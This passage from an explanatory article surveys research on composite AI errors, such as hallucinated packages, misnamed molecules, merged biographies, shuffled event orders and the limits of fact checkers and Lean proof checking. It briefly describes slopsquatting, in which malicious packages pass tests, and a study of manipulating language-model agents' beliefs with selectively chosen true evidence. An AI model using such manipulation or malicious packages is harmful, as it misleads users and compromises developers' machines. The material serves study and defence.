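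Standard-library modules cause a similar problem, because they come with the language and don't need a registry entry. In a test of eight models, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that 24.7% of the Python packages were invented. Without a correction for the standard library, the figure would have been 32.3%.

The same difficulty affects the results for Rust, whose packages are called crates. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) tested six models and classed 22% of the crates in the code they generated as invented. About 45% of these were real modules that the code treated as separate crates. For example, the full name of the standard library's `thread` module is `std::thread`. Using `thread` alone is a composite error if the program hasn't imported it, much like looking for `train_test_split` in the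 wrong module.

However, `thread::spawn` is correct if the program has already imported `std::thread`, and the team's method appears to count any unfamiliar name before a double colon as a crate. Five of the ten most common "invented" names, including "thashset" and "tu32", are real Rust types with an extra "t" in front, which suggests that the extraction program misread tab characters. So the true rate is probably lower than 22%.

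### What running the tests adds

Running a program checks many links at once. Python has to find each module, find each function inside it, and pass the function input that it accepts. A test also compares the result with what the user wanted.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that 79.6% of GPT-4's programs on BigCodeBench ran without crashing, but only 46.0% passed their tests. About four in ten of the programs that ran failed a test. Today's leading models would probably pass more often, since both GPT-4 and the benchmark are older, but their programs can still run and be wrong.

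Fixing a crash doesn't necessarily make a program's answer correct. When the team asked o3-mini to repair GPT-4's faulty programs on DS-1000, the share that ran rose from 76.8% to 85.3%, but the share that passed the tests rose only from 47.7% to 49.3%. The difference was larger for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, where repairs raised the share that ran from 47.2% to 77.9% and the share that passed from 5.9% to 9.7%. Most of the programs that newly ran still failed the tests, and users no longer had a crash to alert them to the error.

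Tests can also reject correct code. For example, a program can set a chart's title in several ways, but the benchmarks' tests accept only one. Overly narrow tests like this accounted for 4% to 16% of the sampled errors.

A weak test makes the opposite mistake and accepts wrong code. Several reasonable-looking tests would miss the error with `np.std`:

- A test that only checks whether the result is a positive number would accept 0.816.
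- A test with the numbers 5, 5 and 5 would pass because both formulas give zero.
- A test with 1,000 measurements that allows a 1% difference would pass because the formulas differ by only about 0.05%.
- A test that expects 0.816 would pass, and a model that misunderstood the request might write exactly that test.

The first three tests look reasonable because the correct program passes them too, but they don't distinguish the two formulas. A small sample of unequal numbers does, but the person choosing it has to suspect this particular mistake or test enough varied cases to find it by chance. The static analysis study can't show how often weak tests miss errors, because the team examined only programs that had failed.

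Tests are also a poor defense against slopsquatting. A developer has to install the packages before running the tests, and a malicious package may run its code during installation. It can also include working versions of the functions the program needs, so every test will pass. A developer needs to confirm who published an unfamiliar package before installing it, or run the tests on an isolated machine where malicious code can do little harm.

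## How can a well-formed chemical name denote the wrong molecule?

A systematic chemical name is a set of instructions for drawing a molecule, written according to the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC). In "2-methylhexane", "hexane" means a chain of six carbons, "methyl" means a one-carbon branch, and "2" means the branch is on the second carbon of the chain. Hydrogen atoms fill the remaining bonds. If a writer types 3 instead of 2, the name is still well formed, but it denotes a different compound.

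Chemistry software often uses SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule as a line of text. Each C is a carbon atom, a bond joins each atom to the next, and parentheses enclose a branch. In SMILES, 2-methylhexane is `CC(C)CCCC` and 3-methylhexane is `CCC(C)CCC`.

Suppose a chemist gives a language model the first string and asks for the compound's name, and the model answers "3-methylhexane". Only the last of these four checks finds the error:

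| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Can a program parse the name? | Pass |
| Does a database of compounds contain it? | Pass |
| Does it have the same formula as the chemist's compound? | Pass. Both are C₇H₁₆. |
| Does it have the same structure? | Fail. The branch is on the wrong carbon. |

A well-formed name that denotes the wrong molecule is a composite error. The formula check is a joint check because it compares the name with the chemist's molecule. But it compares only the number of atoms of each element, so it can't distinguish between the nine compounds with the formula C₇H₁₆.

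Changing the position of one group can greatly change a molecule's effects. Theophylline, an asthma drug, and theobromine, a mild stimulant in chocolate, have the same formula and differ only in the position of one methyl group.

### Aspirin's number on a jar of caffeine

The Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS) assigns registry numbers to substances. Aspirin's is 50-78-2 and caffeine's is 58-08-2. The last digit is a check digit, which anyone can calculate from the others. Starting from the right, multiply the other digits by 1, 2, 3 and so on, add the results, and keep the last digit of the sum:

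- Aspirin: (8 × 1) + (7 × 2) + (0 × 3) + (5 × 4) = 42, so the check digit is 2.
- Caffeine: (8 × 1) + (0 × 2) + (8 × 3) + (5 × 4) = 52, so the check digit is also 2.

If a label gives caffeine the CAS number 50-78-2, the number passes the check-digit test and an existence check, but it denotes aspirin. A single lookup would expose this composite error because each CAS number identifies one substance.

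The check digit catches most typing mistakes. Swapping two different neighboring digits before the check digit always changes the last digit of the sum, because the sum rises or falls by the difference between them, which is 1 to 9. But if someone types 2 instead of 7 in aspirin's number, the sum falls by 5 × 2 = 10 and the check digit stays the same. The result, 50-28-2, is the registry number of estradiol, a sex hormone.

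### Turning the name back into a structure

*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) presents ChemIQ, a set of 816 chemistry questions, some of which test whether models can name molecules correctly. Earlier benchmarks usually accepted a name only if it matched the one in PubChem, a public database of compounds. That is too strict, because one molecule can have several usable names. For example, "5-methylhexane" breaks the IUPAC rule to number the chain from the end nearer the branch, but anyone who follows the name will draw 2-methylhexane.

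ChemIQ compares structures instead, in a round trip:

1. The model receives a SMILES string and writes a name.
2. A program called OPSIN, which contains no language model, converts the name back into a structure.
3. The name counts as correct if this structure matches the original.

If the original is 2-methylhexane, the round trip accepts "5-methylhexane" and rejects "3-methylhexane". OPSIN itself rarely causes errors. About 99.8% of the structures it produces are right, and it converted all of ChemIQ's reference names correctly.

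GPT-4o named none of 100 drug-like molecules correctly. Models that reason before answering did better, naming 29–44% correctly at their highest reasoning settings. OpenAI's o3-mini improved from 10% to 29% with more reasoning, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. The failures can include names that OPSIN couldn't parse, but only names that led to another molecule are composite errors.

Many of the failures involved fused rings, which are rings that share a side. At its highest setting, o3-mini correctly named 39.2% of the molecules without fused rings and 9.1% of those with them. To find out why, Runcie and colleagues attached three halogen atoms, such as chlorine, to simple ring systems. The model numbered the positions correctly at least 80% of the time on single rings, but about 20% of the time on two kinds of fused ring. It could also name most molecules with six different chemical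 groups on a single ring. So it usually recognized the chemical groups, but had more trouble numbering their positions on fused rings.

Runcie, Imrie and Deane ran the round trip on a newer model and many more molecules in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (2026). GPT-5, with a low reasoning setting, correctly named 43.5% of 9,201 molecules that PubChem had added after the model's release. This figure isn't directly comparable with the ChemIQ scores, because the molecules were different and the team left out any whose three-dimensional arrangement mattered. Today's leading models are newer and may score higher.

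GPT-5 was much better at working out the structures than at naming them. When it could answer with a list of atoms and bonds, it was right for 92.3% of the same SMILES strings. A chemist who needs a name would therefore do better to ask a model for such a list and give the list to naming software, such as the program PubChem uses.

### Repairing a string does not correct it

SMILES has strict rules, and models often break them, for example by leaving an extra parenthesis or giving a carbon atom five bonds. A string is valid if software can convert it into a molecule that obeys basic chemical rules. Validity is a format check, and every output can be guaranteed to pass it.

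Tao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?*, do this with a repair program called SmiSelf. It relies on SELFIES, a notation in which every sequence of symbols stands for a possible molecule. SmiSelf works in three steps:

1. It builds a map of atoms and bonds from the broken string, skipping symbols that make no sense.
2. It converts the map into SELFIES, which has built-in limits on each atom's bonds. If a double bond would exceed the limit, for instance, it becomes a single bond.
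3. It converts the result back into SMILES.

Repairing an invalid string rarely recovers the right molecule. It did in one example, where deleting a stray parenthesis from the end of a model's string left exactly the compound that the prompt described. But when GPT-4 wrote molecules to match text descriptions, repairing its strings with SmiSelf raised the share that were valid from 89.9% to 100%, while the share that exactly matched the intended molecule rose only from 28.0% to 28.2%. About one repaired string in 50 was correct. The others became valid descriptions of the wrong molecule, so the chemist lost the warning that an invalid string gives.

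GPT-4 did worse when asked to write SELFIES from the start. After the team deleted symbols that don't belong to the notation, every output was valid, but only 17.9% were correct.

Repair is much more useful when many answers are acceptable. Tao and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 for new acrylates, a family of compounds used to make plastics. Of its strings, 23% were valid and 19% were valid acrylates. After repair, all were valid and 83% were acrylates. A broken string often contained enough of the right pieces to belong to the family, which is easier than matching one particular molecule.

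### Valid, right formula, wrong structure

Newer models show the same gap between validity and correctness. Raja, Morris and Chai (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, also asked models to write molecules from descriptions. With SMILES, 91.6% of GPT-5.4-Mini's answers were valid, but 30.4% were correct. With SELFIES, 88.4% of a small Qwen3 model's answers were valid, but none were correct. These tests may slightly understate the models' accuracy, because a vague description can fit more than one molecule and only one counts as correct.

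Validity can fall as correctness improves, so choosing a model by validity can mean choosing the less accurate one. Microsoft's Phi-4 wrote valid SMILES 71.2% of the time and correct SMILES 1.6% of the time. A version with extensive reasoning training wrote valid SMILES only 35.6% of the time but correct SMILES 5.6% of the time.

*MolQuest* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a harder and more realistic problem. Each model had to identify 530 compounds from laboratory data in recent chemistry papers. It could request measurements one at a time, including the compound's formula and its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, which shows the surroundings of particular atoms. It then submitted a structure in SMILES. The table converts the published percentages for six of the 12 models into counts. Some formula rates are higher than the validity rates, so the formula rates must be shares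 of the valid answers only.

| Model | Valid | Right formula | Right structure | Wrong answers a formula check would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 502 | 456 | 273 | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 513 | 480 | 256 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 518 | 319 | 136 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 512 | 251 | 96 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 358 | 127 | 62 | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 447 | 106 | 39 | 86% |

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the most valid answers, but about three in four were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro gave 274 wrong answers, and a validity check would have caught only 17 of them. A formula check that also rejected invalid strings would have caught 50. The other 224 had the right atoms in the wrong arrangement, like 3-methylhexane in place of 2-methylhexane.

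The formula check catches the largest share of errors in the weakest models. DeepSeek V3.1 often submitted a molecule whose formula contradicted the data, so the check would catch most of its errors. The two Gemini 3 models usually submitted molecules that matched the formula, which made them more accurate but meant the check would miss a larger share of their errors. The pattern was the same with ChatGPT's false references, where better models made fewer errors but simple checks caught a smaller share of them.

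### Can models find errors in descriptions of molecules?

Many chemical claims appear in ordinary prose, which OPSIN can't convert into a structure. A description might state that a molecule has a chlorine atom at position 4 or that it is a derivative of salicylic acid. To test whether models can find mistakes in such text, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MOLERR2FIX*, collected model-written descriptions of 525 molecules, in which chemists identified 1,193 errors. The chemists sorted them into six types:

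| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong chemical group | 318 |
| Wrong class of compound | 303 |
| Wrong parent compound or derivative | 220 |
| Wrong count of atoms or other components | 152 |
| Wrong three-dimensional arrangement | 111 |
| Wrong position number | 89 |

Each model received a molecule in SMILES and a faulty description of it, and had to list the types of error in the description. Grok-3 did best, finding 76.8% of the error types present, and 58.7% of the types it listed were correct. GPT-4o found 52.3%, and about half of the types it listed were correct.

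GPT-4o had the most trouble with numbers. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 12.7% for wrong counts and 7.9% for wrong position numbers. Wu and colleagues suggest this is partly because even textbooks rarely explain in detail how to number fused rings. If so, a model that writes a wrong number is also likely to have trouble detecting it, since both tasks require the same rules.

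Correcting the errors was even harder. When the team marked the faulty passage, no model's corrections agreed with the chemists' more than 12.5% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. Those judgments may be unreliable, given GPT-4o's own results on the detection test.

The benchmark can't measure how often these models raise false alarms, because every description contained at least one error. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better.

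### Invented bacteria

Biologists also build names from parts. In *Escherichia coli*, the first word is the genus and the second, called the epithet, identifies a species within it. Many epithets appear in more than one genus, so two real words can easily form a false name.

Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, invented 200 names of bacteria, 50 of each of these kinds:

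- Two English words, such as "Amber Field"
- Two invented Latin-style words, such as "Solispira lumina"
- A real genus with an invented epithet, such as "Mycobacterium ferrum"
- An invented genus with a real epithet, such as "Temporibacter coli"

A name like "Escherichia aureus" would be a composite error, because it pairs a real genus with a real epithet from another genus, as in *Staphylococcus aureus*. None of the four groups contains such names. The last two contain invented names with one valid part, so the study doesn't measure how well models detect composite names. Composite names are probably harder to spot, because both words are familiar.

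The team asked 57 models how much is known about each species. The prompt told them to answer "limited", "moderate" or "extensive", or "NA" if the species was not real. Even so, 33.6% of the 11,399 answers treated an invented species as real. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for a small Llama model, and was 2.5% for GPT-5.

GPT-5 nano's rate may be low partly because it tends to reject names in general. On a separate list of 3,884 real species, it answered "NA" about twice as often as most other models.

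A database does this job better, as long as the checker searches for the whole name. A missing name doesn't always mean an error, because biologists sometimes move a species to another genus, and a database may have only one of the two names. For example, *Ochrobactrum cytisi* became *Brucella cytisi*.

### When there is no structure to compare with

The round trip works in a benchmark because the testers know which molecule the name should denote. In ordinary use, a model may propose a new compound, and nobody has a correct answer to check the name against.

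If a program can test every condition in a request, it can check the answer without a reference molecule. Runcie and colleagues asked GPT-5 for molecules with one fluorine, one chlorine and one bromine atom at set distances from each other, and usually with particular rings. Any molecule that met every condition was correct. GPT-5 succeeded 64.0% of the time in SMILES, 76.3% with IUPAC names and 95.3% with lists of atoms and bonds, and software could identify every failure. But a program that only examines a molecule's structure can't test whether a drug is safe and effective.

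A report of an experiment is harder to check. Suppose a paper states that a chemist used 3-methylhexane, but the flask contained 2-methylhexane. OPSIN will convert the name into a valid structure, and the sentence will contain no sign of the mistake. A checker needs a second, independent description of the compound. If the paper also gives a registry number or a drawing, a program can compare it with the name, but the two will match if the author worked from the wrong name to look up the number or make the drawing.

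Laboratory data are better evidence because they come from the substance itself. When Han and colleagues built their benchmark, they converted the names in published papers into structures and compared the number of hydrogen atoms in each formula with the NMR data. Chemists then reviewed the entries that looked inconsistent. The methylhexane error would pass this check because both compounds have 16 hydrogen atoms, but a carbon NMR spectrum would reveal it, since 2-methylhexane produces six signals and 3-methylhexane produces seven. Without a spectrum or a sample, nobody can tell from the name alone which compound the chemist had.

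## Can a text made only of true statements mislead?

A text can mislead even if a fact-checker can confirm every statement in it, because the writer can still get the links between them wrong. These links include which person a sentence is about, which of two events came first, and whether one caused the other, and no database lists them. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the mountain's height doesn't explain the city's population.

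### Split, check and average

The usual way to check a long text automatically is to split it into short statements and check each one. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the best-known version:

1. A language model splits the text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. A person or a model looks for support for each statement in a trusted source, such as Wikipedia.
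3. The score is the share of statements that the source supports.

A biography with 30 statements, 24 of them supported, scores 80%. The biographies that ChatGPT wrote for the original study averaged 58.3%.

Splitting sentences into separate claims lets a checker show which detail is wrong. In 40% of ChatGPT's sentences, the source supported only some of the information. A checker that gives each sentence a single verdict has to treat a sentence with one wrong date the same as one that is wholly invented.

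FActScore checks each statement in a text separately against a source, so it misses any error that lies in how the statements fit together. Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the method: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a statement, all statements matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Chiang and Lee identify a fourth, that a text made only of true statements is always true.

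### Two people in one biography

Wikipedia has pages on two people named Dick Hanley, a swimmer and a figure in American football. When Chiang and Lee asked a Llama 2 model for a biography of Dick Hanley, it gave the swimmer's year of birth, 1936, and the football figure's year of death, 1970. Wikipedia supports every statement in the biography, so the biography's FActScore is 100%, even though it combines two people's lives into one.

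To measure how often this happens, they collected 500 names that several people share. For each name, they gave each model five related Wikipedia passages and told it to write a biography from those passages alone. They also designed a stricter score, D-FActScore, which groups the statements that a reader would take to be about the same person, finds the Wikipedia page that best matches the group, and checks the whole group against that page only.

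Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |

FActScore ranks Llama above Tulu, but D-FActScore reverses the order. Llama often copied sentences from the passages, which made each statement accurate, but it was worse at separating facts about different people. Its output typically read like one person's biography but combined facts about 1.7 people on average. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

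Citations would not have exposed the error, because each statement can correctly cite a page that supports it. A larger model didn't help much either. In an automated test on all 500 names, Llama 2 scored 86.4% with 70 billion parameters and 86.0% with 13 billion. The automated test is also too lenient. On the biographies that people had scored, it detected only about half of the gap between Llama's two scores. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, but FActScore would still give a merged biography a perfect score.

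### True events in a false order

Changing the order of events can change who seems at fault. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) describes a story in which Mike is violent toward Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

They built a benchmark of such summaries, called MontageLie, from 1,303 source texts. About half are scripts of television episodes and half are passages from books, and each came with a correct summary. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turned each correct summary into four false ones:

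1. It listed the events in the summary in chronological order.
2. A program shuffled the list.
3. The model wrote a new summary from the shuffled list, one event at a time, treating each event as happening after the ones before it.

The four versions differ in how many pairs of events are in the wrong order. Ten events form 45 pairs. The easy version inverts 80–90% of them, or 36 to 40 pairs, the medium version 55–65%, and the hard version 30–40%. The extreme version inverts only 5–15%, or 3 to 6 pairs, so most of the story stays in order and the error is harder to notice.

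Two annotators compared 200 of the false summaries with the correct ones. They judged that at least 98% at each level kept the events intact, and that at least 96% changed the overall meaning.

Each checker scored the correct and false summaries against the source text. The results are AUC values, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen correct summary scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A perfect checker gets 100, and one that guesses gets 50.

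| Checker | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore, which checks sentences | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen3-32B, reading the whole summary | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o mini, reading the whole summary | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

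FActScore did no better than guessing, which was almost inevitable because shuffling the events leaves the individual statements unchanged. ROUGE, an old measure that counts matching words and phrases, did slightly better, with an AUC of about 54. GPT-4o mini's AUC rose by almost 14 points when it read the whole summary instead of separate statements, so splitting the summary had removed evidence that the model could partly use.

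Still, 64.23 is a poor result for the best whole-text judge. Part of the reason may be that the sources are long, averaging about 4,200 words, and a judge has to find each event in them to work out the true order. The annotators had an easier job, since they compared two short summaries.

The team also had GPT-4o mini retell every summary with a different narrative technique, such as a flashback, without changing its meaning. The judges' scores barely changed, which the team counts as a strength. But a judge that is largely insensitive to order would also give similar scores, so this is weak evidence that the judges tracked the chronology.

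Nobody seems to have published a rerun of MontageLie with newer judges. Today's leading models would probably do better, since all the models tested are small or old by current standards, and within the Qwen3 family the average rose from 50.90 for the smallest model to 63.49 for the largest. A better model wouldn't help FActScore, though, because FActScore checks statements one at a time, regardless of their order.

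### Adding a check on order

DoveScore, in the last row of the table, is the repair that Zheng and colleagues propose. It splits a summary into events and descriptions, such as "octopuses have three hearts", and checks each against the source. It then takes the events that passed and compares their order in the summary with their order in the source. The order score is 1 minus the share of inverted pairs, and the full formula is:

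DoveScore = α × (share of events that are correct) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions that are correct)

Here α is the share of all statements that are events. Suppose a summary has ten events and ten descriptions, all true, so α is 0.5. If 38 of the 45 pairs of events are in the wrong order, the order score is 7/45, or about 0.16. The DoveScore is then 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 = 0.58, while FActScore would give the same summary 1.

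DoveScore beats FActScore by almost 15 points on average but beats the best whole-text judge by only one. At the extreme level, it does worse than both GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-32B reading the whole summary. The formula suggests this is because a single mistake in checking the statements can rank the false summary higher. If only four of the 45 pairs are inverted, the false summary scores about 0.96. If the checker wrongly rejects one event in the correct summary, that summary scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.95.

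The formula also treats all pairs of events alike. It penalizes swapping the outing and the violence no more than swapping two unrelated events, although only the first swap shifts the blame. The team thinks the step that sorts the events most needs improvement. They also caution that a language model wrote all the false summaries, which may not resemble misinformation written by people.

### Does splitting help?

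Researchers disagree about whether splitting a text makes fact-checking more accurate. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) gives the usual argument for splitting, that short statements are easier to verify and reveal where an error is. *CREDENCE* (2026) adds that a checker reading a compound claim all at once can be swayed by the parts that are right. If the evidence strongly supports two of three parts but contradicts the third, the checker may miss the contradiction.

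The measured benefits of splitting are inconsistent. In tests for *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy, had mixed effects on specialized checkers, and multiplied the time and cost by two to four. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting made models worse at checking claims about numbers, mainly because some of the smaller questions concerned side issues and misled the models.

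The evidence supplied with each statement may be part of the explanation. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims into statements raised the F1 score on one dataset by about 6 points when each statement came with its own matching evidence. When the checker received the same evidence for every statement, the gain disappeared, and on another dataset the score fell by almost 7 points. The results of splitting therefore depend partly on how well the search that follows finds evidence for each statement.

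Database designers have a rule for deciding whether they can split a table without losing information, but fact-checkers have no similar rule for text. *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 works and found no criterion that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. This gap matters for anyone who wants to split claims to check facts or oversee AI systems.

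### How much context should a statement keep?

"All taxes must be paid by April 15" may be true in an article about the United States and false elsewhere. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, argue that fully atomic statements often lose this kind of context. They propose that a good statement should be clear without the surrounding text and add only the context needed to make it clear.

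The second condition matters because every added detail needs support too. For example, a rewriting program changed "The album was released in 2018" into a statement that the compilation album "Blackpink in Your Area" came out that year. If a source gives the date but doesn't mention that the album is a compilation, it no longer supports the whole statement, and a checker may reject the statement even though the date is right. In a controlled test, unnecessary additions like this affected 1.7% to 9.6% of statements, depending on the rewriting method.

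Gunjal and Durrett tried several methods on 726 statements from the merged-biography study. Their own adds a short description, such as a profession, when a name could refer to several people. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page:

| Form of the statement | All statements judged correctly | Unsupported statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
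| Atomic | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Rewritten freely with context | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| Rewritten with a short description | 74.7% | 38.8% |

Context helped, but even the best method missed about six in ten of the unsupported statements. The overall accuracy doesn't reflect this because most of the statements were supported.

More recent methods try to keep context while still locating errors. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores a core statement with separate qualifiers. For the claim that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments, the core is the population figure, and the year and the exclusion are qualifiers. If only the year is wrong, the claim gets two points out of three. A checker that treats the claim as one unit would give it zero, and one that drops the qualifiers might miss the error.

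With its largest Qwen model, TriQua produced scores that differed from human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 8.5 and 9.0 for two rival methods. The gain is small, and the test can't show whether TriQua catches composite errors, because the human scores come from the original FActScore study, in which annotators judged each statement separately.

In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a model to identify relations such as cause and time before splitting a sentence, and to preserve them in the statements it writes. If a statement keeps its "because", a checker can test the causal link along with the two facts. Across six tests, this method reached an average F1 of 71.75%, compared with 65.51% for FActScore's splitting method, and produced about 8 statements per text instead of 23. But the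 training changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping the relations.

### Checking the relations themselves

*LOREFACT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, checking the logical relations between statements separately from the facts. It gives the example "Because Mars has a smaller mass than Earth, it rotates slower than Earth." Mars does have less mass and rotate slightly slower, but a planet's mass doesn't directly determine how fast it spins. In a pilot study on 50 examples from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, three tools that split texts into statements lost the logical relation in 48%, 60% and 78% of cases.

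Their own checker examines each sentence twice. One branch splits it into statements and checks them as usual. The other decides whether the sentence expresses a cause, a condition, an order in time, or a contrast (signaled by a word such as "although"). If it does, the program searches the web for evidence, and five language models vote on whether the relation holds. The Mars sentence gets 1 for its facts and 0 for its logic. If both count equally, it scores 0.5, which is high for a sentence whose main point is false. The method looks for relations one sentence at a time, so it could miss a false order of events that builds up over a paragraph, as in MontageLie.

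To test such checkers, the team had GPT-4o write 1,080 texts and had annotators label the 5,706 logical statements in them. The team asked for errors, so 4,429 of the statements are false. A checker's precision would therefore be much higher on this set than on ordinary text. Some of the false statements also contain a false fact, so not all of them are composite errors.

Other methods cover different relations. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) compares the causal relation in a claim with the one in the evidence, so it can catch a claim that one event caused another when the evidence indicates that the first prevented the second. *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) models how passages of evidence support or contradict each statement and one another. In one example, a statement supported by one passage and contradicted more strongly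 by another has a 32% chance of being true. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises the chance to 59%. The method therefore doesn't need FActScore's assumption that the source never contradicts itself. But it doesn't model relations between the statements in the text, so it could give both facts about Mars a high probability and still miss the false "because".

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) criticizes repairing the method by adding a score for event order to the list of statements. The result is still a list, and it can't represent how the statements are grouped or what the text leaves out.

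### False or only misleading

A text can mislead without stating anything false, even about how its parts are related. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) discusses a sentence saying that John "had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Readers usually infer that the fight came first, and often that it contributed to the decision. If John had decided before the fight, the sentence is misleading but literally true, because "and" doesn't specify an order.

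One way to tell a misleading text from a false one is to add the missing truth and see whether the text contradicts itself. "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her, but not in that order" makes sense, so the original was only misleading. "Because Mars has less mass it rotates slower, but not because of its mass" is a contradiction, so the original was false and, unlike the sentence about John, is a composite error.

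MontageLie probably contains both false summaries and summaries that only mislead. GPT-4o mini had to treat each event as happening after the previous one but avoid unnecessary linking phrases. A summary that says "after the outing, Mike became violent" is false, while one that just mentions the outing before the violence may only mislead.

Some fact-checking systems translate claims into formal logic and accept those that follow from known facts. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion must be true whenever they are. This guarantees a true conclusion, but it doesn't stop readers from inferring more than the conclusion says. Chan and colleagues start from one known fact, that tariffs for France will go up 10%, and derive statements such as these:

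| Statement that follows logically | What readers tend to infer |
|---|---|
| Tariffs will go up 10% for France or for some other European countries. | Tariffs for other countries might go up. |
| If interest rates don't fall, tariffs for France will go up 10%. | If interest rates fall, the tariffs won't go up. |
| It is possible that tariffs for France will go up 10%. | They might not go up. |

In formal logic, "A or B" is true whenever A is true. So is "If P, then A", which is false only when P is true and A is false. All three statements are therefore true, but the known fact doesn't support the first two inferences and contradicts the third.

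These examples are contrived, and the argument rests on earlier research about how people reason rather than on a new experiment. Chan and colleagues expect some readers to object that propagandists would rather make a plain false claim than a careful "or" statement. They reply that automated systems could learn to write whatever passes a logical filter.

They suggest having a language model list what readers are likely to infer from a claim, then checking each inference with formal logic. The more inferences fail, the lower the claim's score. They have not tested this, and it could raise many false alarms, because readers make reasonable inferences that don't follow logically. For example, they say that someone who hears that the Federal Reserve might raise interest rates can reasonably infer that it might not. The model could also list inferences that no reader would make.

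Language models can themselves draw unsupported conclusions. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies feeds of posts that are each true but together lead a model to accept a claim that the evidence doesn't establish. Such a model might predict well what readers will infer but be poor at judging whether the inference is justified, a step that Chan and colleagues leave to formal logic.

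## What does a proof checker leave unchecked?

A fact-checker that splits an essay into statements loses the links between them. Formal proofs keep those links because each step names the earlier lines it depends on. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes formal proof as exhaustive checking down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking, and the program most popular with mathematicians is Lean.

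### Why checking each step is enough

Here is a very short proof:

1. Every multiple of 4 is even. (A known theorem)
2. 12 is a multiple of 4. (By calculation)
3. 12 is even. (From lines 1 and 2)

A program checks line 3 by confirming that it follows from lines 1 and 2 by a rule of logic. If someone replaces line 2 with another true statement, such as "15 is a multiple of 5", line 3 no longer follows, and the check fails even though every line is true. Lean checks the whole step, including its links to earlier lines.

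If every step passes, the conclusion must be true. If it were false, some line of the proof would be the first false one, and every line it cites would be true. But the rules of logic never lead from true statements to a false one, so there can be no first false line. The only assumption is that the axioms, the statements the proof starts from, are true.

This works for proofs of any length. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors. An independently written checker accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean itself relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, to check every proof.

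### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but it can't confirm that this statement is faithful, or equivalent in meaning to the mathematician's informal one. If the statement isn't faithful, a valid proof and a real theorem can form a composite error, because the proof doesn't prove that theorem.

For example, Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. They include no negative numbers, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. Now consider this statement, in which ℕ stands for the natural numbers:

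`theorem never_negative (a b : ℕ) : 0 ≤ a - b`

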